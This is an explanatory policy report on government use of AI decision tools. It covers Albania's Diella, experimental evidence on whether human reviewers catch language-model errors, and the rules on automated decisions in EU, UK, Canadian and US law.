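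On 17 November 2026 the government used Diella to present a new procurement model (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). Rama said there that work on the new electronic system was about to start, and that Diella was being prepared to help at every stage, from technical specifications to the evaluation of bids. But decision-making "will remain human", according to the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. A week earlier, 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* had reported that Rama's aim was procurement entirely with AI. Both statements can be true if AI does everything except award the contract. In that case Diella only supports decisions, despite its ministerial title, and officials keep the power that Rama had proposed to take from them.

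The presidential decree that appointed Rama as prime minister in 2025 also made him responsible for Diella. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out that provision and a related one, but a majority of the court refused on 8 October 2026. The court held that the use of a technological tool cannot create, transfer or replace public powers, according to the decision printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026).

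The court published its full reasons in November. It described Diella as a program for processing procurement data that has no legal capacity and is not a minister in the legal sense, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions. The decrees survived partly because the majority found that they had not created a minister. A company that lost a tender because of a bad score from Diella would have to take its complaint to people.

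Another weakness of the argument from bribery is that someone has to choose the criteria a model applies, supply its data and control access to it, and that person can take a bribe. Changing one weight in the scoring could bias every tender while the results still looked neutral. Prosecutors accuse the heads of the state agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. By August they had charged the director and deputy director but had not indicted them, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, IntelliNews reported. The government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable, which would be an improvement over a committee that meets in private, provided that the auditors don't work for the agency that runs the model.

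Rama's own figures suggest that a country can restrict favouritism while officials still make the decisions. At the November event, he said that direct negotiation without competition had fallen from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025. Diella had not evaluated any bids by then. The drop doesn't prove that the tenders were honest, since the figures would count a rigged tender as competitive.

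## Does human review catch a model's mistakes?

Officials often miss a model's mistakes, although most arguments for leaving decisions to them assume that they will notice a wrong answer when they read it. In Victoria, a manager approved the child protection report that counted the doll among the parents' strengths. South Africa's draft AI policy got past several groups of senior officials with invented sources in it. Scandals include only the failures that became public, so we need experiments to estimate how often review works.

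### Five ways to miss page 41

If the model recommends refusing the warehouse worker's claim, the caseworker who reviews the recommendation could go wrong in at least five ways.

The best-known problem with human review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. An official who has approved sixty sensible recommendations since Monday may approve the next one without opening the file. Relying on a tool that is usually right is reasonable, but she gets no warning when it is wrong. People also sometimes reject good advice because it came from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of child-welfare staff in the United States, cites earlier findings that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, and that having to answer to others for a decision reduces it.

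Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and questioning it when it doesn't. If the caseworker half believes that people with foreign surnames exaggerate their illnesses, she may immediately approve the tool's recommendations to refuse their claims but check the file before refusing anyone else, and each approval will look like normal use of the tool.

A draft can also anchor her. After reading "no good cause shown", she may ask whether that is a defensible view of the file instead of what she would have concluded herself. In the experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people made a guess, saw a language model's guess and could then revise their own. They moved towards the model's guess even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right.

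A human reviewer may lack time. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that human overseers "are on a tight schedule", according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Courts have this problem even without AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines the Superior Court of Los Angeles, where companies that buy unpaid debts can win a case by default if the debtor doesn't respond. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each request and must verify more than a dozen legal requirements. The files average 55 pages, which leaves about four seconds a page. The court rejected none of the 92 requests in a random sample, although the researchers found that six had defects that should have prevented judgment.

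Finally, the reviewer may not have the source document. If she sees only the half-page summary, reading it carefully won't tell her what else the document said.

### The errors left after review

A reviewer corrects some of the model's mistakes, but she also spoils some of its correct answers. Let e be the model's error rate, d the share of its errors that she catches and puts right, and f the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly changes. The error rate after review is

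e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The errors left after review are the ones the reviewer misses plus the ones she adds. Suppose a model gets 5% of 1,000 claims wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors but wrongly changes 2% of the correct outputs. Of the model's 50 errors, she catches 30 and misses 20. She also introduces errors into 19 of the 950 correct outputs. That leaves 39 errors, only 11 fewer than without review.

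| Model's errors per 1,000 | Errors caught (d) | Correct outputs spoiled (f) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 2% | 39 |
| 50 | 90% | 2% | 24 |
| 50 | 30% | 2% | 54 |
| 50 | 60% | 0% | 20 |
| 50 | 60% | 5% | 68 |
| 10 | 60% | 2% | 24 |

Small changes in f matter so much because f applies to 950 claims and d to only 50. Cutting f from 2% to zero removes more errors than raising d from 60% to 90%.

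Review reduces total errors only if f is below ed/(1 − e). That limit is about 3.2% with the first row's figures, but it falls to 0.6% in the last row, where the model makes one-fifth as many errors. A reviewer who changes 2% of correct outputs would therefore reduce the old model's errors but more than double the new model's. A department that upgrades its model should check whether review still helps.

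The formula counts all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. If the 30 corrections reverse wrongful refusals and the 19 new errors are claims paid by mistake, many people would accept the exchange.

### Predictions about teachers

The best-known experiments on public-sector decisions predate the spread of LLM assistants. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

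The 605 participants in the first study were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second study, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

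The third study tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the general public for other reasons, and the study can't separate the scandal's effect from those.

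The lack of automation bias in these studies is only limited reassurance, because they compared trust in a machine with trust in an expert. People who trusted both too easily would have produced the same result. A predicted score is also much easier to question than several fluent paragraphs of reasons from a language model.

### Caseworkers with a deliberately unreliable chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested how people respond when a chatbot's accuracy changes. They recruited 125 caseworkers, with four years' experience on average, from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for public benefits. These caseworkers advise applicants but don't decide claims.

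Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance rules. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that government staff commonly make, and asked the caseworkers not to use Google or any other tool. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions and controlled how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

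The control group got 49% right. Caseworkers with the least accurate chatbots (53–73% correct) got 57% right, and those with the most accurate (96–100%) got 76%. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* sums up the trial as an average improvement of 40%. This average hides what happened when a suggestion was wrong. For the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants, caseworkers answered correctly at these rates:

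| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

The results on easy questions are the most worrying. Three-quarters of caseworkers answered these correctly unaided, but fewer than a third did when the chatbot suggested a wrong answer. Experience hardly helped, and participants' opinions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its real accuracy. They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and they didn't agree significantly more often with better chatbots.

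Caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. On hard questions, they got only 65% right when the chatbot's answers were all correct, although they could have scored 100% by copying them. Once the chatbot was more than about 80% accurate, further improvements helped caseworkers less and less, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau".

These results can serve as estimates of d and f. On the 35 questions, caseworkers answered correctly 19% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, so d is about 19%. They answered incorrectly 27% of the time when it was correct, so f is about 27%. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, the formula gives about 300 errors per 1,000 questions, six times the chatbot's own 50. That 30% error rate is roughly in line with the 24% for caseworkers who had the best chatbots.

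Caseworkers would probably catch more mistakes at work than they did in this experiment. The participants were answering unfamiliar questions, not approving a finished decision. They couldn't look anything up, nothing depended on the result, and 37% failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. But an official with no time and no source to consult is in much the same position, and the experiment suggests that her general experience may not be enough to catch a model's mistakes. The median time per question was 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without, so caseworkers were not spending extra time on checking.

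Changing the imaginary client's age or sex did not significantly affect accuracy, with or without suggestions. This is mild evidence against selective adherence, though the Dutch finding concerned ethnicity.

### Law students with a page reference

Worledge and colleagues got a much better result by putting the evidence next to the advice. They worked with the Los Angeles court to build an assistant, based on GPT-4.1, that checks a debt case against seven legal requirements. It marks each one "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and highlights, on the original page, the passages it relied on. Before the model writes its explanation, software discards any quotation it can't find in the file.

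The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then asked each to review 12 cases, with at most ten minutes per case. They randomly chose who could see the assistant's advice. The correct answers came from independent assessments of each case by three research assistants.

| Requirement | Students alone | Model alone | Students with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment proved and within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
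| Balance of the debt proved | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address proved | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average of all seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% |

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster than students without it. They took about 37 seconds per requirement rather than 49, or just over four minutes per case rather than just under six. The court's own attorneys now spend about as long on a case as the students with the assistant did.

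On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant beat both the unaided students and the model working alone. Their advantage over the unaided students is clear, but their advantage over the model is small and not statistically significant. The exception was the requirement that the amounts match. Students with the assistant rejected 17 of the 18 requests that failed it, against 11 for those without it, but they also rejected more of the valid requests and ended up less accurate than the model.

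The averages give an estimate of f here too. The model alone was wrong about 7.3% of the time, and students using it were wrong about 6.3% of the time. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the model's mistakes. If students caught just over half, they must also have spoiled roughly 3% of its correct answers, and more if they caught more. So although review helped in this study, the errors students introduced cancelled out much of the benefit.

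Very few of the cases had serious defects. Students with the assistant rejected 9 of the 11 cases that should have failed outright, and students without it rejected 8, so this trial can't show whether the tool prevents the worst injustices. Most of the requirements were also questions of fact that could be answered by finding the right page. A highlighted sentence may not settle a different kind of question, such as whether a claimant had good cause.

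### What Copilot users said about checking

In its 2024 Copilot trial, the Department for Business and Trade asked users to record whether they had checked each output, and whether checking took more or less time than it would have without Copilot. The evaluation breaks down the answers by task but doesn't give the overall share of outputs checked or checking times in minutes, so readers can't tell from it how carefully staff reviewed Copilot's work.

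| Task | What users reported |
|---|---|
| Writing an email | Less time on checking in 51% of uses |
| Transcribing or summarising a meeting | Less time in 48% |
| Checking their own writing | Less time in 45% |
| Presentations | More time in 30% |
| Reviewing code | More time in 29% |
| Scheduling | No check, or no fair comparison, in 36% |
| Data analysis | No check, or no fair comparison, in 15% |

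Less time spent checking could mean that Copilot's emails had fewer mistakes, or that officials read them less carefully. To find out which, the department would have had to check the sent emails for errors. The last two rows are hard to interpret because they combine people who didn't check with people who had nothing to compare. The scheduling figure also comes from very few uses. The data analysis figure is more troubling, since Copilot users did worse on spreadsheets when researchers watched them work.

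The department also asked whether users had encountered false or misleading information presented as fact. Of the 300 who returned usable diaries, 22% said yes, 43% said no and 11% weren't sure. Most of the rest didn't answer. A "no" may mean that Copilot made no mistakes or that the user missed them. People who used it only to polish their own emails also had little chance of seeing a mistake of this kind.

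In interviews, users said they regularly checked outputs, but some were less thorough with material they weren't going to share. Lighter checking is sensible for a list of ideas but riskier for a summary that an official reads alone before advising a minister, because nobody else will notice what the summary left out.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. Requiring human review anyway makes a flawed tool look safe, so an agency can adopt it without fixing it. When something goes wrong, the supplier and the agency can both blame the official who approved the decision.

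Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then examine that case and reject it.

Reviewers sometimes catch a model's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* looked at staff who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made their system show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, which probably helped. The trial with law students also counts against the claim that people can't supervise a model.

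Both studies show that review can work when the reviewer has independent evidence, but neither supports a rule that only requires a human to review the output. Green wants agencies to prove that review works before they rely on it. The Los Angeles researchers ran their trial before the court had adopted the tool, which is close to the order he recommends.

A better objection is that approval in advance can't replace review of individual cases. Nobody at a public hearing on the benefits model will find the hospital letter in the warehouse worker's file. A hearing could also make a bad tool seem legitimate as effectively as a signature does, especially if few people attend and the supplier presents the evidence. Departments need to test a tool before adopting it and check cases afterwards. Still, Green seems right that the presence of a reviewer is not evidence that a tool is safe.

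### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Page-level citations have the best support. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made them more likely to accept a model's answer, whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them less likely to accept wrong answers. In *Confirmation bias*, however, people who saw the model's arguments did better when its guess was wrong. The law students' results are consistent with sources being helpful, but every student who saw the assistant's advice also saw its citations, so that trial can't show how much the citations contributed.

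Giving reviewers the passage itself, so they don't have to look for it, seems to matter. In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people's accuracy depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right, and the number of non-AI web pages they consulted had almost no effect. People may consult more pages when a question is hard, which could hide some of the benefit of checking.

Citations won't reveal an omission or an outdated source. Caseworkers who tried a chatbot built by the company Nava worried about outdated rules and wanted a "last updated" date on every answer. Such a date would be easy to add, and seeing "2019" next to the 13-week limit might have prompted the caseworker to check it.

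Another remedy is to have officials judge the case before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first, with 199 participants on a nutrition task. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest, which suggests that staff would try to avoid them.

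People who answer a question before seeing a model's advice can still misjudge that advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic or estimation questions, saw a model's advice and answered again. Some got advice with a disclaimer about relying on it, advice with uncertain passages highlighted, or advice that only implied the answer. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. In the formula, a general warning can raise both d and f, and f applies to far more cases.

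Having officials judge a claim before they see the assistant's advice also uses up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save. A department could require this step only for difficult claims and a random share of the others. Officials should record their first answer before the advice appears, because otherwise they can skip the step.

Many managers will want to track the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. It is easy to collect, but by itself it doesn't show whether reviewers are changing the right outputs. In the worked example, the reviewer changes 30 wrong outputs and 19 correct ones, so her override rate is 4.9%. She misses 40% of the model's errors, but a manager who knows that the model is wrong 5% of the time might conclude from her override rate that she catches almost all of them. A rate near zero is more informative, because it means that reviewers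 can't be catching many of the model's errors.

Monitoring the override rate can also change it. In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), online workers sorted images with AI advice. They followed the advice less and became less accurate when they knew that the person evaluating them could see how much they relied on it. A caseworker whose manager expects a 5% override rate may start overriding correct decisions to reach it.

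Random audits avoid this problem because they measure whether decisions were right. A second official would redo a sample of claims from the full files, without seeing the model's answer or the first official's. The sample needs to include both approved and changed outputs. In the example, the second official would find that 19 of the 49 changes and about 2% of the approvals were wrong. Together with the model's original answers, these results give e, d and f.

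No experiment covered here tested whether audits improve reviewers' work. But the Los Angeles researchers found the six defective requests by auditing, after ordinary review had missed them all. Each assessment took about 14 minutes, and each of the 188 cases had three, so the audit took roughly 130 hours. The assessors also disagreed on some requirements, so an audit needs a way to settle disputes. A department could save effort by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many of them reviewers catch, provided that it stops the planted errors before they reach a claimant.

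The evidence for giving reviewers more time is mostly indirect. Unaided students rejected a larger share of defective requests than the court did, and they had up to ten minutes per case. But they also had a checklist, which the court didn't use as standard, and they knew they were in a study. Neither the caseworker trial nor the student trial gave some people more time than others, so the effect of each extra minute is unknown.

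A department still has to choose how long to spend on each file. Reviewing 1,000 files as long as the court's would take 67 hours at four minutes each, or about 235 hours at 14 minutes each. If the department has only 67 hours, it could thoroughly review the 285 or so files where a mistake would do the most harm, such as refusals, and audit a small random sample of the rest. The remaining claims would then go out without anyone checking the model's work, and the department should say so instead of having someone sign them unread.

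## What does the law require before a model may decide?

In the EU and the UK, the main restrictions on automated decisions depend on whether the model or an official made the decision. This question arises when a department sends out a model's refusals unread. It also arises when officials sign every refusal without opening the file, although their managers may think the signature settles the matter. Canada and the US federal government mostly avoid the question by regulating any tool that contributes enough to a decision, even if an official makes it.

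### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it rests "solely" on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of sickness benefit clearly meets the first and third conditions. The second is more difficult, because if "solely" is read literally, one click by an official would take the refusal outside Article 22.

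The EU's Court of Justice made that reading much harder to defend in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret and said its customers made the actual decisions (CJEU, 2023).

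The German court handling OQ's case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The EU court held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the number. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling relied on a factual finding about how banks behaved. The same software could therefore count as making decisions in one office and only giving advice in another.

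Where Article 22 applies, it forbids the decision unless an exception covers it, whether or not the person objects. A decision is excepted if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. A benefits office has no contract with a claimant, and it is doubtful that someone who needs the money can consent freely, so in practice the office needs a law. That law must at least let the claimant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. To use health data, such as the hospital letter on page 41, the office would also need the claimant's explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

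### The Austrian job centre algorithm

The SCHUFA case concerned a private company and its customers. Two weeks after the ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to a public body whose staff made the final decisions.

The Austrian employment service, AMS, built a tool that sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low chances of finding work. *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) lists inputs including age, gender, health and care responsibilities. AMS meant to concentrate its help on the middle group, where it expected to make the most difference. The data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, a few months before its national launch.

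AMS replied that its advisers would make the decisions. According to Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the official text of the ruling, the authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but objected that the guidelines didn't bind AMS and that outsiders couldn't check whether staff followed them. A lower court sided with AMS, but the Supreme Administrative Court disagreed and sent the case back. It held that telling advisers not to accept the results unquestioningly did not, by itself, rule out that the results were decisive.

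In 2025 the lower court annulled the ban again, this time permanently. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* describes the dispute as being about whether the tool would have significantly influenced advisers' decisions. This was hard to determine because the authority had stopped the tool before there was any national record of how often advisers departed from it.

### An official who nearly always agrees

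The court's test concerns whether officials rely on the model, but an acceptance rate only measures how often they agree with it. If officials accept 980 of a model's 1,000 recommendations on late claims, the rate is similar to the German banks' "almost all cases". Officials who read every file carefully would also accept 98% of the recommendations if the model were very good.

A department could test whether a model's recommendations change officials' decisions by having other officials decide the same claims without them. If those officials refuse 300 claims, and officials who see the recommendations refuse 390, the model has probably caused around 90 extra refusals. If both groups refuse the same 300, the model has changed little, however often officials agree with it. Courts would probably also look at simpler evidence, such as whether officials opened the files and how long they took.

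The Austrian court applied the SCHUFA ruling to a single public body, so the ruling probably also covers a model that a department runs itself. A government lawyer could still argue that it doesn't, because the court in SCHUFA was worried about a gap between two organisations, and here one organisation has all the information. An LLM recommendation probably counts as an automated decision if officials accept it without examining the claim, but probably not if they check it against the file. Even the half-page summary could count if it settles the outcome in practice, since SCHUFA's score didn't propose an outcome either.

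A person subject to an automated decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how a phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU court held that such a customer is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. This standard is hard to meet with a language model because, although a department can list the documents and instructions it gave the model, the model's own account of its reasons may be wrong.

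National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and can order a public body to stop, as Austria's did. Each country decides whether its authority can also fine public bodies. Article 22 may change, so a department should check the current wording before relying on it. Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained* (2026) notes that the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, in a separate bill from its changes to the AI Act.

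### The EU AI Act

The GDPR regulates the use of personal data, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The list also includes some uses in asylum, policing, education and hiring, and a system stays on it even if an official signs the decisions.

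Suppliers of high-risk systems must test and document them and build in logging. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, they must also design each system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A department that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, and tell people when such a system is used to help make decisions about them.

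The oversight duty covers several ways review fails, including the lack of authority that left NEH's acting chairman unable to save grants. But it doesn't require reviewers to spend a minimum time on each file or catch a minimum share of errors.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will now apply to systems such as a benefits model from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) explains that the delay gives time to prepare the necessary standards and support.

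According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers both the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties that follow. Another chapter of the Act gives people the right to ask what part a high-risk system played in a decision that harmed them. That right depends on the classification, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027. A claimant refused in December 2026 has to rely on the GDPR and national law.

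Most of what officials do with assistants will stay outside the high-risk rules even then. Finding a passage in a manual, taking minutes and drafting a press release are not on the list. The Act also exempts some tools used in listed areas if they don't materially influence the outcome. These include tools that do a narrow procedural task, polish work a person has finished, or prepare material for an assessment. Software that turns scanned letters into text should be exempt, and so should a tool that corrects the grammar of a refusal an official wrote.

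The file summary is a borderline case because it is preparatory work, but leaving out page 41 changes the outcome. The exemption also does not cover any system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as health or reliability. A paragraph on whether the claimant seems credible would count as profiling, though a plain list of dates might not. The supplier first assesses whether its own product is exempt, and must document that assessment.

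### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept a close copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision.

The test rules out signing off without any review, but Parliament didn't define "meaningful". LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance for local government from a London technology body and the law firm Shoosmiths, interprets the law as requiring review that is timely, competent and more than "a token gesture". With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations declaring that particular arrangements do or don't count as meaningful. In principle, a minister could declare that a quick approval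 is meaningful, and claimants would lose their safeguards even if officials worked exactly as before.

The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them, and the official doesn't have to use that opportunity. This difference supports a strict reading of "meaningful" for everyone else, because Parliament evidently knew how to write a rule that an unused power to override would satisfy.

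Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the reform as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A council no longer needs one of the old exceptions to let a model decide on parking permits, but it must tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The reform changes much less for sickness benefit, because the stricter rule still covers health data. Without the claimant's explicit consent, a department needs a substantial public interest and, in practice, a law that requires or authorises the decision. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 is such a law. It lets a computer make many benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Parliament passed it with ordinary software in mind. A claimant could dispute whether an officer can be responsible in the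 same sense for a language model whose answers nobody can fully predict. But the department would start from a stronger position than AMS did, because the Supreme Administrative Court found no Austrian law that authorised AMS's tool.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, enforces these rules. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* notes that the Act also gave it wider powers and, from 19 June 2026, set up a statutory complaints regime. Organisations must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, according to the National Law Review. But a claimant can't easily use these provisions to prove that an official's involvement was not meaningful, because the department has the logs.

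### Canada's impact levels

The Canadian Treasury Board's rules on automated decisions are binding on federal departments and also cover tools that only assist officials. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the rules apply if a system makes or supports a decision affecting someone's rights, privileges or interests, even if an officer makes the final decision. They cover a tool that recommends denying a benefit and one that summarises a client's information for the officer who judges eligibility. The tool that produced the half-page summary without page 41 would therefore fall under the directive, whether the tool or the officer really made the decision.

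The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, with the significant exception of the tax agency. It doesn't apply to clerical checks, such as whether an applicant has filled in every field, or to fixed legal rules that need no judgement, such as a minimum age. It also excludes research, brainstorming and drafting that don't affect anyone's rights. Tests on sample data are exempt, unlike pilots that affect real clients.

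Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire and publish the results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The percentage that determines the impact level is

score = raw risk points / 169

If the department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, it first deducts 15% from its raw risk points.

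| Score | Level | Impact | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | Little or none | The system |
| 26–50% | II | Moderate | The system |
| 51–75% | III | High | A person |
| 76–100% | IV | Very high | A person |

The last column comes from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The current questionnaire still ties the extent of human involvement to the impact level.

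A benefits model that scores 90 risk points, or 53%, is at Level III, so a person must make the final decision. If the department also scores 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, the 90 falls to 76.5, or 45%. That puts the model at Level II, where it may decide alone. This makes some sense, since a well-tested system with a good appeals process may need less review than a bad one. But departments answer the questions themselves, and the instructions tell them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department that knows little about its model's risks can get a lower risk score.

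The directive also requires departments to tell people that a system is involved, train staff and have outside experts review the system, with stricter requirements at higher levels. At those levels, a department that denies someone a benefit must give them a meaningful explanation with the decision and tell them how to challenge it. Enforcement is internal to government, and the Treasury Board can impose whatever measures it considers appropriate under the law on public finances. The directive gives claimants no dedicated regulator to complain to, but they can still use ordinary appeals and the courts.

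### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

The US has no federal equivalent of Article 22. The main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent to federal agencies in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to government services. AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so a model's draft refusal can be a principal basis even if the caseworker also reads the file.

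Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding on critical federal benefits. An official who disagrees has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. High-impact uses require testing before deployment, an impact assessment with an independent reviewer inside the agency, continued monitoring, staff training and suitable human oversight. An agency that doesn't meet these requirements must stop using the tool.

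The exceptions are fairly wide. Limited pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them, even when they affect real people, whereas Canada's rule does not exempt such pilots. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, but the agency must publish a summary of the waiver where the law allows. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so a state office running its own benefits programme doesn't have to follow it.

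People harmed by a decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". But the minimum requirements don't include telling people that a model was involved or giving them reasons. Constitutional rights and ordinary administrative law still apply, and the judge in the humanities grants case held officials responsible for classifications they had taken from ChatGPT.

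Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop contacted 28 of them for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The State Department's list didn't describe an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. Several departments, including Justice, Homeland Security and Health and Human Services, had not published updated lists.

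Some agencies reduced their duties by reclassifying their tools. The Department of Energy changed Microsoft 365 Copilot at one of its laboratories from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted it from the requirements. This may well have been correct, because a tool that tidies emails is rarely a principal basis for a decision. But a general assistant can both draft emails and recommend refusals, so a label for the whole product doesn't show how officials use it.

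### One refusal in four systems

Suppose a model reads the warehouse worker's file, recommends refusing his claim and drafts the letter. In the first office, the caseworker approves the letter in under a minute, as she does with nearly every draft. In the second office, another caseworker reads the whole file and forms her own view before approving anything. The US column applies if the benefit is federal.

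| | EU | UK | Canada | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First office: do the rules on automated decisions apply? | Probably, under Article 22 | Probably, as her involvement isn't meaningful | Yes | Yes |
| Second office: do they apply? | Not Article 22, but the AI Act will cover the tool from December 2027 | No | Yes | Probably, if the draft is still a principal basis |
| Could the model send the refusal alone? | Only with legal authority and safeguards, plus a public-interest basis for the health data | Much the same, because of the health data | At Levels I and II | The memorandum doesn't ban it, but requires suitable oversight |
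| Reasons specific to automation | Meaningful information about the logic | Information about the decision | Meaningful explanation of a denial at higher levels | None in the memorandum |
| Main enforcer | Data protection authority | Information Commissioner's Office | Treasury Board | The agency itself and OMB |

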